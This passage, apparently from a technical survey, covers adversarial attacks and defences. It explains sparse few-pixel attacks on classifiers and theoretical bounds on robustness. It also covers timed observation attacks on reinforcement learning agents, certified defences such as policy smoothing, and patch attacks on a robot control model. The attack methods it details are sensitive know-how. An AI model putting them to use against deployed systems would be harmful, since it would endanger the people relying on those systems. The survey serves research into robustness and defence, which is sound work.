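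Suppose there are three expressions, with values of 5, 2 and −6, and the attacker wants the signs −, +, +. Raising the first feature by one unit changes the three values by −3, −1 and 2, and raising the second by one unit changes them by 1, 2 and −1. Changing only one feature cannot produce the right signs. For example, raising the first enough to make the third value positive also makes the second value negative. Raising both by $c$ gives values of $5-2c$, $2+c$ and $-6+c$, which have the right signs when $c$ exceeds 6. Different starting values would change only how large $c$ must be.

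Shamir and colleagues proved the general version. If some combination of changes to $k$ features shifts each expression toward its sign in the target cell, an attacker can reach that cell from any starting point by making those changes large enough.

They then estimated how often such a combination exists when the hyperplanes are random. An attacker who changes one feature needs about as many features to choose from as there are sign patterns, roughly a million. An attacker who changes two can also vary the ratio of the changes, and the paper proves that each pair of features yields exactly 40 patterns. With 250 features there are 31,125 pairs, which yield about 1.2 million patterns, slightly more than the number of cells.

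That last count is a heuristic, because different pairs can yield the same pattern. If the pairs were independent, they would cover about 70% of the cells, but in an experiment with a random matrix they covered only 35%. Coverage rises quickly as features are added, so two-feature attacks start to become common at roughly 250 features but don't yet work in most cases.

The result also describes typical hyperplanes, not all of them. If every feature is below 1 in one cell and above 2 in another, an attacker has to change every feature to move an input from the first cell to the second. Such cells require two hyperplanes per feature.

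### Steering a network with the same few pixels

The second argument covers networks built from rectified linear units (ReLUs), which pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero. Such a network is linear within each region of inputs where the same units are active. To make a network with $m$ classes treat an input $x$ like some input $y$ from the target class, the attacker proceeds as follows:

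1. Move in a straight line from $x$ to $y$ and record the $m$ class scores along the way.
2. Return to $x$, choose $m$ features and freeze all the others.
3. Solve for the changes to the $m$ features that make the scores follow the recorded path. Within one linear region, this means solving $m$ equations with $m$ unknowns.
4. At the edge of the region, work out the new equations and continue until the scores equal those of $y$.

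The resulting input gets the same scores as $y$ but differs from $x$ in at most $m$ features. The attacker may need thousands of steps, but changing the same features again doesn't raise the ℓ0 count. For example, raising the same ten pixels by 0.01 a thousand times changes only ten pixels, but the Euclidean (ℓ2) length of the change grows to 31.6, so the argument doesn't apply to ℓ2 attacks.

The steps can fail in several ways. If fewer than $m$ units are active in some layer, the matrix can't be inverted, and the equations may have no solution. Shamir and colleagues dismiss this problem because a random square matrix is invertible with probability one, but a trained network isn't random. The path can also get stuck at the edge of a region, when the equations on each side give a step back towards the other. The attacker can get past the edge by changing one extra feature, which raises the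 count to $m+1$. The steps may also shrink and stall before the scores reach their target. The paper leaves open whether an attacker can always avoid this, so its argument is not a complete proof.

Shamir and colleagues tested it on an MNIST network with one hidden layer and ten classes. They chose the 11 pixels that varied most across the training images and ran 1,000 randomised attempts. Many attempts failed, but changing those 11 pixels by different amounts turned a 7 into each of the other nine digits. They found no adversarial examples by changing only 10 pixels.

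An attack can succeed by changing far fewer than $m+1$ features. The method reproduces every class score of another image, while an ordinary attacker only needs a wrong class to score highest. For ImageNet's 1,000 classes, the formula gives 1,001 features, but σ-zero typically needed to change 23 values or fewer.

### The limits of the pixel range

The main objection is that the method lets features take any value. In the three-expression example, the first feature must rise by more than 3 no matter how far the second moves, but a pixel scaled between 0 and 1 can move by at most 1. Such a limit can determine whether an attack succeeds. The linear model with 1,000 equal weights, which withstood changes to 50 features within the valid range, would fail if an attacker could move a single feature by 51.

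Shamir and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis doesn't apply directly to images. They suggest that an attacker could stay within the range by changing more features by smaller amounts, but leave the trade-off as an open question.

*The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* (Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel, 2021) gives a later account that keeps pixels in range but measures changes by their ℓ2 length. It starts from the observation that natural images lie near a surface with far fewer dimensions than the input space. Early in training, the decision boundary moves close to this whole surface, and later it bends slightly to put each training image on the correct side. A very short step off the surface is then enough to cross the boundary. On CIFAR-10, attacks forced to stay on an approximation of the surface needed perturbations about six times as long. This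 could explain why tiny dense changes work, but it doesn't answer the objection to the sparse argument.

### Coin flips and the square root of n

Other researchers have derived limits that respect the pixel range, using a property of probability called concentration of measure. Consider a classifier that reports whether heads are in the majority among 10,000 fair coin tosses. The number of heads has a standard deviation of 50, so about 95% of the time it is within 100 of 5,000. Turning over about 100 coins, or 1% of them, is therefore usually enough to change the answer. With a million coins it takes about 1,000, or 0.1%. The number of changes needed grows with $\sqrt n$, where $n$ is the number of features (here, coins), so the share of features that must change shrinks as $n$ grows.

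Choosing another rule doesn't help much. If the classifier reports whether the number of heads is even, turning over one coin always changes the answer. A theorem by Michel Talagrand covers every rule, as long as the features are independent. If a set of outcomes $A$ has probability $P(A)$, then

$$\Pr[\text{more than } k \text{ changes are needed to reach } A] \;\le\; \frac{e^{-k^2/n}}{P(A)} .$$

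Any yes-or-no rule about the outcome of 10,000 coin tosses gives one of its two answers at least half the time. At most 3.7% of outcomes would need more than 200 coins turned over to get that answer.

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, applied this to images with every feature between 0 and 1. Let $U$ be the highest density that a class reaches anywhere, on a scale where uniform random noise has a density of 1. If the classifier assigns that class to at most half of all possible inputs, then a random image from the class is either already misclassified or can be misclassified after at most $k$ changes, with probability at least

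$$1 - 2U e^{-k^2/n} .$$

The theorem is strongest for pure noise, where $U$ is 1. Even then, it guarantees success on half the images only once the attacker can change 33 pixels of an MNIST-sized image or 457 values of an ImageNet-sized one. Real networks fail after far fewer changes, so the theorem can't explain most of their weakness.

It also counts a change of label as a success even if the correct label has changed too. In the coin example, an attacker who turns over 100 coins changes which side has the majority, and the classifier reports the new majority correctly. Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody (2018), in *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning*, avoid this problem by requiring the classifier to be wrong about the altered input. They assume that the classifier already makes some errors and apply Talagrand's theorem to the set of inputs it gets wrong. If inputs have 10,000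 independent features and the classifier errs on 1% of them, at least 99% of inputs can be turned into misclassified ones by changing at most 304 features.

These theorems show that such changes exist, but not that an attacker could find them. But for independent features, *Computational Concentration of Measure* (2019) shows that an attacker can find them in polynomial time, without trying every combination.

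### Features that repeat one another

Pixels in a photograph are far from independent. Suppose all 10,000 coins show the same side as the first. A majority vote now gives the right answer even after an attacker turns over 4,999 of them, and with more coins it can withstand more changes.

Even so, no classifier can resist unlimited changes. If two inputs from different classes differ in 100 features, changing 50 of those features in the first input and the remaining 50 in the second can produce the same input. The classifier gives that input a single label, which must be wrong for at least one of the originals. A classifier can therefore resist $k$ changes to either input only if the two differ in more than $2k$ features.

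Pal, Vidal and Sulam (2024), in *Certified Robustness against Sparse Adversarial Perturbations via Data Localization*, show how to build a classifier from this separation. If almost all images of each class lie in their own region, and almost none lie within $2k$ changes of another class's region, a classifier can label everything within $k$ changes of a region with that region's class. Only the few exceptions remain vulnerable. Their classifier, Box-NN, uses box-shaped regions and gave better certificates than earlier methods on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST over a wide range of budgets.

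They also prove a partial converse. If a classifier resists $k$ changes on nearly all inputs, at least one class must fit almost entirely into a region of volume at most $C e^{-k^2/n}$, where $C$ depends on the classifier. They infer that ImageNet must have this property, because people still recognise its images after a few pixels change. This inference is weak for so few changes, because with 20 changed values in an ImageNet-sized input, the exponential is 0.997 and the theorem barely restricts the data. An earlier paper, *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* (Pal, Sulam and Vidal, 2023), gives similar results for ℓ2 attacks and notes that proving a robust classifier exists doesn't generally provide a way to build it.

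#### How concentrated are real images?

*The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues, 2026) estimates how much of the input space real image classes occupy. It encloses each class in a box aligned with the class's main directions of variation and writes the box's volume as $e^{-\lambda n}$. If the class lies inside the box, its density must reach at least $e^{\lambda n}$ somewhere. At that density, Shafahi and colleagues' sparse bound gives no guarantee unless $k$ exceeds about $\sqrt{\lambda}\, n$.

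For photographs of vegetable seeds at 32 by 32 pixels, $\lambda$ averaged 0.80, so the bound guarantees that a classifier is vulnerable only if the attacker can change about 2,750 of the 3,072 values. At 96 by 96 pixels, $\lambda$ averaged 2.91, and the bound doesn't guarantee vulnerability even if the attacker can replace the whole image.

These estimates are rough. A 96 by 96 colour image has 27,648 values, and the researchers needed altered copies of their photographs to reach at least 30,000 images per class. A box around so few images could easily be too small, which would make $\lambda$ too high. But $\lambda$ would have to be wrong by a very large factor for the bound to be informative about attacks that change a few dozen values.

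The same study found that larger images were easier to attack by one measure. For a classifier built on the CLIP image encoder, the mean squared change needed to fool it on 90% of the seed photographs fell tenfold as the images grew from 64 by 64 to 400 by 400 pixels. The total Euclidean length of the change, which is not averaged over the values in the image, roughly doubled. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open whether the trend comes from the geometry of the data or the design of the networks.

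### Discarding extreme values

Delgosha, Hassani and Pedarsani (2021), in *Robust Classification Under $\ell_0$ Attack for the Gaussian Mixture Model*, worked out the best possible defence for one simple kind of data. The data has two equally likely classes and $n$ features. Each feature averages $1/\sqrt n$ in one class and $-1/\sqrt n$ in the other, with independent normal noise of standard deviation 1. A single feature barely helps identify the class, but the sum of all $n$ identifies it with an error rate of 15.9%.

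Features in this model have no upper or lower limit, so an attacker can flip the sign of that sum by changing a single feature. The remedy is truncation, in which the classifier multiplies each feature by its weight, discards the $k$ largest and $k$ smallest products, and adds up the rest.

Suppose the products are 0.9, 0.7, 0.5, 0.4, 0.3, −0.1 and −0.2, which add up to 2.5. If an attacker changes the first to −50, the ordinary sum falls to −48.4. With $k$ = 1, the truncated sum is 1.8 before the attack. Afterwards, the classifier discards −50 and 0.7, and the remaining products add up to 0.9. No change to a single feature can lower the truncated sum further.

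Truncation also shows that not every piecewise linear classifier is vulnerable to sparse attacks, contrary to a conjecture by Shamir and colleagues that Delgosha and colleagues repeat as fact. Sorting numbers requires only maxima and minima, which a ReLU network can compute exactly, since $\max(a,b) = a + \max(b-a, 0)$. A ReLU network can therefore compute the truncated sum and resist changes of any size to $k$ features. The steering method fails on such a network because the classifier discards a feature once its value becomes extreme. Moving the feature further then does not change the score, so the equations have no solution.

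#### How many changes truncation tolerates

As $n$ grows, truncation keeps the error rate close to 15.9% as long as the attacker's budget grows more slowly than $\sqrt{n/\log n}$. With a budget of $\sqrt n \log n$, no classifier can do better than guessing in the limit, because the attacker can replace just enough values to make every feature follow the same distribution in both classes. With a million features, this takes about 800 changes on average, or 0.08% of the input.

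The guarantee for truncation becomes useful only at enormous sizes. The paper's bound on the error rate is

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{2\log n}} + \bar\Phi\!\left(1 - \frac{16k\sqrt{2\log n}}{\sqrt n}\right),$$

where $\bar\Phi(z)$ is the chance that a standard normal variable exceeds $z$. With a million features, this stays below 50% only for budgets of up to five features. Truncation probably tolerates many more, because the proof uses generous constants.

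Accuracy falls when some features are much more informative than others, because the most informative features are the best to attack. In one of the paper's examples, a single feature has an average of $n^{-1/3}$, and ignoring it raises the attack budget the classifier can tolerate from roughly $n^{1/3}$ to roughly $n^{1/2}$, with almost no loss of accuracy. Sometimes the classifier has to ignore many informative features. If these account for half of the squared signal, the error rate rises from 15.9% to 24.0% even without an attack.

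*Binary Classification Under $\ell_0$ Attacks for General Noise Distribution* (2022) truncates the features' likelihoods instead and proves that this is optimal in the limit for a much broader class of noise than normal noise. *Efficient and Robust Classification for Sparse Attacks* (2022) combines truncation with adversarial training and shows that this is close to optimal for normal noise.

The $\sqrt n$ limit arises because each feature becomes less informative as $n$ grows. If the averages were 1 and −1 for every $n$, about 84% of the features would have the sign of the correct class. With 10,000 features, a majority vote on the signs would typically fail only after an attacker reversed about 3,400 of them. The number of changes the classifier could withstand would then grow in proportion to $n$.

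### What training adds

Some vulnerability is therefore unavoidable, but how much depends on the data. Every classifier is vulnerable to about $\sqrt n$ changes when the features are independent and each carries little information, but a classifier can resist far more changes when the classes differ in many features. For this reason, Shafahi and colleagues call the general question of whether adversarial examples are inevitable "ill-posed". They add that nobody can know the exact distribution of real images.

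Training also matters, as the 20-pixel tests of differently trained CIFAR-10 networks showed. To separate the effects of data and training, Shafahi and colleagues enlarged MNIST digits by replacing each pixel with a square block of identical pixels. They proved that doubling the width and height also doubles the ℓ2 perturbation needed to fool the best possible classifier, so the larger images are no harder to defend in principle. Networks trained normally were still much more vulnerable on the larger images, but the robustness of adversarially trained networks grew as predicted.

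Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, propose that superposition may make networks vulnerable to adversarial attacks. A network in superposition represents more concepts than it has neurons, so the concepts overlap and an attacker can activate one by slightly activating many others. In small artificial networks, more superposition generally made attacks more damaging, and adversarial training reduced superposition. In ResNet18, an image classifier, they could measure superposition only indirectly, but it again appeared lower after adversarial training. They limited all their attacks by ℓ2 length, so the experiments don't show whether reducing superposition would also protect a network against a few large changes.

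## What protects an agent when the attacker picks the moment?

Robust accuracy gives every test image the same weight, but some of an agent's frames matter far more than others. Suppose an attacker perturbs all 1,000 frames of a game of Pong. One agent chooses the right action on 950 of them, and it loses no points because its 50 mistakes all come while the ball is far away. Another is right on 990, but its ten mistakes each come as the ball reaches the paddle, so it loses ten points despite its higher accuracy (99% against 95%). An attacker who knows which ten frames matter can do the same damage to the second agent by perturbing only those.

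High accuracy on the critical frames may not be enough either. If an episode has 100 moments when one wrong action would end it, and the agent has an independent 99% chance of withstanding an attack at each, it survives attacks at all 100 only 37% of the time.

### Keeping the action stable

The most common starting point for defences is the state-adversarial model, which Zhang, Chen and Xiao (2020) proposed in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*. In this model, the attacker shows the agent a false state $\hat s$ from a permitted set $B(s)$. The agent acts on $\hat s$, but the environment responds according to the true state $s$. In *Pruning Cannot Hurt Robustness* (2025), for example, $B(s)$ contains every state within a distance $\epsilon$ of $s$, in the ℓ2 or ℓ∞ norm.

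Zhang and colleagues found that ordinary adversarial training, borrowed from image classification, did little for many of these tasks. They instead penalised the agent for changing its mind. In one version, training minimises

$$L(\theta) + \kappa \sum_{s}\; \max_{\hat s\in B(s)} \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid s)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot\mid \hat s)\big),$$

where $L$ is the usual training loss and $\kappa$ sets the weight of the penalty. The second term plays the same role as in TRADES. The method made PPO, DDPG and DQN agents considerably more robust to a range of white-box attacks, with both discrete and continuous actions.

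Since $s$ belongs to $B(s)$, an attacker in this model may leave any frame unchanged. The worst attack in the model therefore does at least as much damage as any timed attack with the same $\epsilon$. But the model doesn't limit the number of strikes, so its worst case doesn't show whether an agent fails after five strikes or only after 500. The penalty also gives every sampled state the same weight, including states where a wrong move is harmless.

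### Training on the worst case

*Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (2021) trains the agent against a learned attacker instead of using the penalty. When the agent's policy is fixed, finding the most damaging perturbations is itself a reinforcement learning problem, so the method alternates between training the attacker and training the agent. This attacker can learn perturbations that cause losses many steps later. However, it can freely perturb every frame, so it never has to learn when to attack and when to wait.

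Liang, Sun and colleagues' WocaR, published in 2022, estimates the worst case without running an attacker, as Wang, Zhu and colleagues note in *CIVA* (2026). Let $A(s')$ be the set of actions that a permitted perturbation can induce in the next state $s'$. WocaR learns a second set of action values,

$$Q^{\text{worst}}(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{a'\in A(s')} Q^{\text{worst}}(s',a')\Big],$$

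and trains the policy to raise these along with its ordinary return. This is the attacker's planning recursion with an unlimited supply of strikes. If the estimates were exact, they would be a lower limit on the return under any timed attack with the same cap on each perturbation. WocaR also weights its stability penalty by the gap between the best and worst Q-values, so it concentrates on states where a wrong action is costly. That makes it better suited to timed attacks than an equal penalty everywhere, although its attacker still has no limit on strikes to manage.

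In 2024, Liang and colleagues turned to perturbations linked across time. Besides capping each perturbation at $\epsilon$, they limit how much it can change between steps:

$$\|\delta_t\|\le\epsilon, \qquad \|\delta_t-\delta_{t-1}\|\le\bar\epsilon .$$

They treat training as a game in which the agent and the attacker each learn to respond to the other's past strategies, and they test this method on simulated robots. It is useful against a sensor error that drifts or an attacker who pushes steadily in one direction, but it models a sudden strike poorly. If the attack's maximum strength $\epsilon$ is 0.1 and its maximum change per step $\bar\epsilon$ is 0.02, an attacker starting from zero needs five steps to reach full strength and five more to return. This rule excludes an isolated full-strength strike, which a timed attacker may want.

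### One budget for the whole episode

Kumar, Levine and Feizi (2021), in *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning*, don't try to keep individual actions fixed. They put a lower limit on the return of the whole episode. Their agent adds fresh Gaussian noise, with standard deviation $\sigma$, to every value it observes and then follows its usual policy. The attacker has a single budget:

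$$\sqrt{\textstyle\sum_t \|\delta_t\|_2^2}\;\le\; B .$$

Suppose the noisy agent achieves some result, such as winning a round, with probability at least $p$ when nobody attacks. Under any attack within the budget, it still achieves that result with probability at least

$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p)-\frac{B}{\sigma}\right),$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below $z$, and $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of that function. An agent that wins 95% of rounds without an attack is sure to win at least 74% if $B$ equals $\sigma$, and at least 36% if $B$ is twice $\sigma$.

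To bound the average return, the method applies the formula to the share of episodes that reach each possible score. If an agent can score 0, 10 or 20 points, and it scores at least 10 in 99% of episodes and 20 in 90%, it averages 18.9. With $B$ equal to $\sigma$, an attack can't push those shares below 91% and 61%, or the average below 15.2. *Breaking the Barrier* (2024) uses the same formula to bound percentiles. At that budget, the median return under attack is at least the 16th percentile of returns without an attack.

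#### Why the timing doesn't matter

For a single image, the standard proof compares two noise distributions with the same shape, one centred on the true image and one on the attacked image. This proof fails for an episode because an attacker can watch how the agent reacts at one step and adapt the next perturbation, which changes the shape of the second distribution.

To get around this, Kumar and colleagues first show that some fixed choice works at least as well for an attacker as acting randomly. They then work backwards through the episode, moving the attacker's remaining budget into earlier steps without raising the worst-case probability, until all of $B$ is applied to one number in the first observation. Gaussian noise has the same spread in every direction, so only the total length of the perturbation matters. The problem reduces to two Gaussian distributions whose centers are a distance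 $B$ apart, and their overlap gives the formula.

The first frame isn't necessarily the best one to attack, because the bound has to hold for every possible game, including one that the first observation decides outright. In such a game, the attacker can lower the probability to exactly the bound. In most games, the actual worst case is milder.

Suppose an attacker has a budget of 1 for the whole episode, measured as the square root of the sum of the squared strike lengths. The attacker can make one strike of length 1, 25 strikes of length 0.2, or 100 of length 0.1, at any steps. No fixed limit on each step allows the same set of attacks. In an episode of 100 steps, a cap of 0.1 per step rules out the single strike of length 1. A cap of 1 per step allows it, but also allows 100 such strikes, which would require a budget of 10.

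Certificates for individual actions also cannot guarantee a return if even one step is unprotected, because that step may change everything that follows. *CROP* (2021) includes a method that explores each action the attacker might cause at such steps and takes the lowest return it finds. With ten such steps and two possible actions at each, it may have to explore 1,024 courses of play.

#### Why a few pixels escape the guarantee

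A guarantee with an ℓ2 budget covers faint changes to whole frames much better than large changes to single pixels. If an agent wins all of 10,000 noisy test rounds, its winning probability under that noise is at least 0.9997, with 95% confidence. When the noise has a standard deviation of $\sigma = 0.1$, this guarantees that the agent wins at least half its rounds against any attack with an ℓ2 budget of up to 0.34. Changing all 7,056 values in an Atari frame by 0.001 gives a change of length 0.084. The guarantee therefore covers 16 such frames, whose combined length is 0.336, whichever frames the attacker picks.

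Turning one black pixel white is a change of length 1, against which the formula guarantees about 3 wins in 100 billion. Qu and colleagues ruined a Breakout agent's score by changing one pixel in each of six frames on average, which can have a total length of about 2.4. Guaranteeing a win in half the rounds against a change of that length would take a $\sigma$ of about 0.7, and that much noise would obscure a picture whose values lie between 0 and 1. Protecting against unlimited changes to a few pixels requires another kind of randomness, such as randomised ablation, which blanks out pixels.

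### What the guarantees are worth in practice

Kumar and colleagues tested policy smoothing on two control tasks, CartPole and Mountain Car, and two Atari games, Pong and Freeway. Their main attack used its limited budget only when it could force an action whose Q-value was sufficiently far below the best one. On CartPole and a one-round version of Pong, the return guaranteed to the smoothed agent was higher than the return the undefended agent achieved under this attack.

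On CartPole, the agent earns one point for each step it keeps a pole upright, up to 200. Even if it scored 200 in each of 10,000 noisy episodes, the limited sample would still cap the certified return.

| Attacker's budget for the episode | Highest certified return out of 200 |
|---|---|
| $\sigma$ | about 197 |
| $2\sigma$ | about 175 |
| $3\sigma$ | about 110 |
| $4\sigma$ | about 40 |

More noise therefore extends the guarantee to larger budgets, but only if the agent can still do its job. *Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding under Observation Attacks* (2026), which trains several agents to reach their goals without colliding, found that adding noise with a $\sigma$ of 0.1 reduced the success rate to about 65% when there was no attack. Its final system omits the noise and so loses the guarantee.

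Smoothed agents also did much better under attack than their guaranteed minimum. Kumar and colleagues couldn't tell whether the guarantees were too cautious or the attack was too weak. An attacker can work out what a smoothed agent does on average, but can't predict the noise it will draw at a particular step.

The method failed on a full game of Pong, which continues until one player has 21 points, where it guaranteed a lower score than the undefended agent achieved under attack. The proof allows for a game in which one perturbation ruins every later round, whereas a real attacker has to disturb each round separately. If spoiling one round takes a perturbation of length $b$, spoiling 25 takes a total length of $5b$. To cover that larger perturbation, the method would need five times as much noise, but a longer game doesn't make the agent able to tolerate more noise.

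#### Newer training methods

Training can raise the certified return without changing the proof. *CAMP in the Odyssey* (Wang, Moore and colleagues, 2025) trains a DQN agent to widen the gap between its two highest Q-values under noise, while a second network, trained in the usual way, guides its choice of action. On a version of CartPole that shows the agent five frames at a time, this doubled the certified return at a $\sigma$ of 0.4 for budgets between 0.2 and 1. The gains on Atari were smaller, and training took about twice as long on most tasks.

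CAMP's certificates cover timed attacks, but the attacks in its experiments used their budget from the first step onwards. Wang and colleagues give this as one reason the agents' returns exceeded the certified level. A better-timed attack could lower the measured returns, though not below that level.

Li, Panda and Xiang (2026), in *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations*, certify a measure that punishes unreliable agents:

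$$\frac{1}{\beta}\log \mathbb{E}\big[e^{\beta R}\big], \qquad \beta<0 ,$$

where $R$ is the return. An agent that scores 100 in nine episodes out of ten and 0 in the other averages 90, but with $\beta$ = −0.05 it rates only 45. Training agents to avoid risk generally raised their guarantees, most clearly at large budgets, until the agents became so cautious that the guarantees fell again. The attacker again has one budget for the episode and can spend it at any step. The budget can use the ℓ1 or ℓ2 norm but not the ℓ0 count, so the problem with single pixels remains.

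### Limiting the number of strikes

*ReCePS* (Mu, Marcolino and colleagues, 2023) gives tighter ℓ2 guarantees and also certifies the return when an attacker can change a limited number of the agent's actions, which is closer to the timed attacker's budget. The agent protects itself by sometimes taking a wrong action on purpose, so that a few wrong actions no longer prove that anyone interfered.

A cruder bound than theirs illustrates this. Suppose there are two actions and the agent takes the one it didn't intend with probability $e$. An attacker who reverses the agent's intention at one step makes any particular action at most $(1-e)/e$ times as likely. After $k$ strikes, any sequence of actions, and so any kind of failure, is at most $\left(\frac{1-e}{e}\right)^k$ times as likely as before. With $e = 0.3$ and three strikes, the factor is 12.7, so a failure rate of 1% can rise to at most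 12.7%. With $e = 0.1$, the factor is 729, so the bound for the same failure rate exceeds 100% and is useless.

If the agent acts only on its current observation, altering $k$ observations can change at most $k$ of its intended actions, however large the alterations are. A limit on the number of changed actions would then also cover attacks with unlimited pixel changes. An agent that acts on the last four frames loses some of this protection, because one false frame can affect four decisions.

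Mu and colleagues tested the idea on CartPole against a version of Lin and colleagues' preference-gap attack, and found that more deliberate randomness made the agent more robust. But an agent that errs on purpose in 30% of steps can't be used for tasks where one wrong action can be fatal, such as driving a car.

### Does memory help?

An agent that remembers earlier frames can rely less on any single frame. Schott and colleagues cite two studies in which recurrent networks, which carry information from step to step, reduced the effect of perturbing individual frames.

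The experiments in *CIVA* partly support this. The target was DreamerV3, an agent that keeps a running internal picture of its surroundings. On a simulated walking task, each attack could change every colour value by up to 24/255. Computing a new perturbation for each frame cut the return by only 1.8%, while adding one fixed perturbation to every frame cut it by 23%. CIVA, which lets its perturbations change gradually, cut it by 26%. The agent's memory seems to average out perturbations that change direction every frame, but not ones that stay fixed or change slowly.

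Smoothness may not explain the whole difference, because the weakest attack was designed to change the agent's actions, while CIVA was designed to lower the agent's estimate of future reward. All the attacks continued on every frame once they began. The result suggests that the effect of an isolated strike would fade quickly in such an agent, but the experiment didn't test a strike at the worst possible moment.

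Showing the agent more frames without adding a defense can make it easier to attack. Kumar and colleagues found that an undefended CartPole agent was much more vulnerable with five frames of observations than with one. They attribute this to the larger input, which has 20 numbers instead of four. In their tests, a perturbation also stayed in the agent's input until the altered frame dropped out, so a single perturbation could influence five decisions.

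### Falling back and recovering

A safety shield checks each action and replaces dangerous ones with safe alternatives. Schott and colleagues note that this works only for hazards that designers can identify and measure in advance. If the attacker falsifies observations, the shield also needs a sensor that the attacker doesn't control. Otherwise, it will let the agent hit an obstacle that the altered image hides.

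An agent can also fall back on acting on a predicted frame, as the Atari agents with the frame-prediction detector could. The attacks in those tests came at random steps, so the results don't show how well this works when the attacker waits for a moment when the frame is hard to predict.

Wu and colleagues studied recovery in their patch experiments with the robot control model OpenVLA. They collected states from which the robot would finish its task if the patch disappeared but fail if it stayed. They then trained a recovery adapter, a small add-on to the model, to produce from the patched image the movement that the original model would have produced from a clean one. In the tests, the adapter took over one or five movement chunks after the patch first clearly affected the robot, with the patch still in view. The table gives the percentage of episodes in which the robot finished its task.

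| Tasks | No defence | Adapter after 0.4 seconds | Adapter after 2 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-Long | 7.7 | 47.4 | 20.5 |
| LIBERO-Goal | 21.4 | 88.1 | 39.3 |

Each run had fewer than 30 episodes, but the effect of delay is large on both sets of tasks. The special training states seem to matter much less, because ordinary fine-tuning on images with patches pasted in did about as well, reaching 48.7% and 85.7% at the shorter delay. Training on images with altered colours and brightness didn't help.

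The experiment set the takeover times in advance, so a real system would also have to detect the attack within 0.4 seconds to match the better results. Leaving the adapter on all the time might work better, because it hardly changed the success rate when there was no patch. The tests didn't include brief, well-timed strikes. A strike lasting a few frames could end before the adapter took over, and the robot would then have to recover from wherever the strike had left it.
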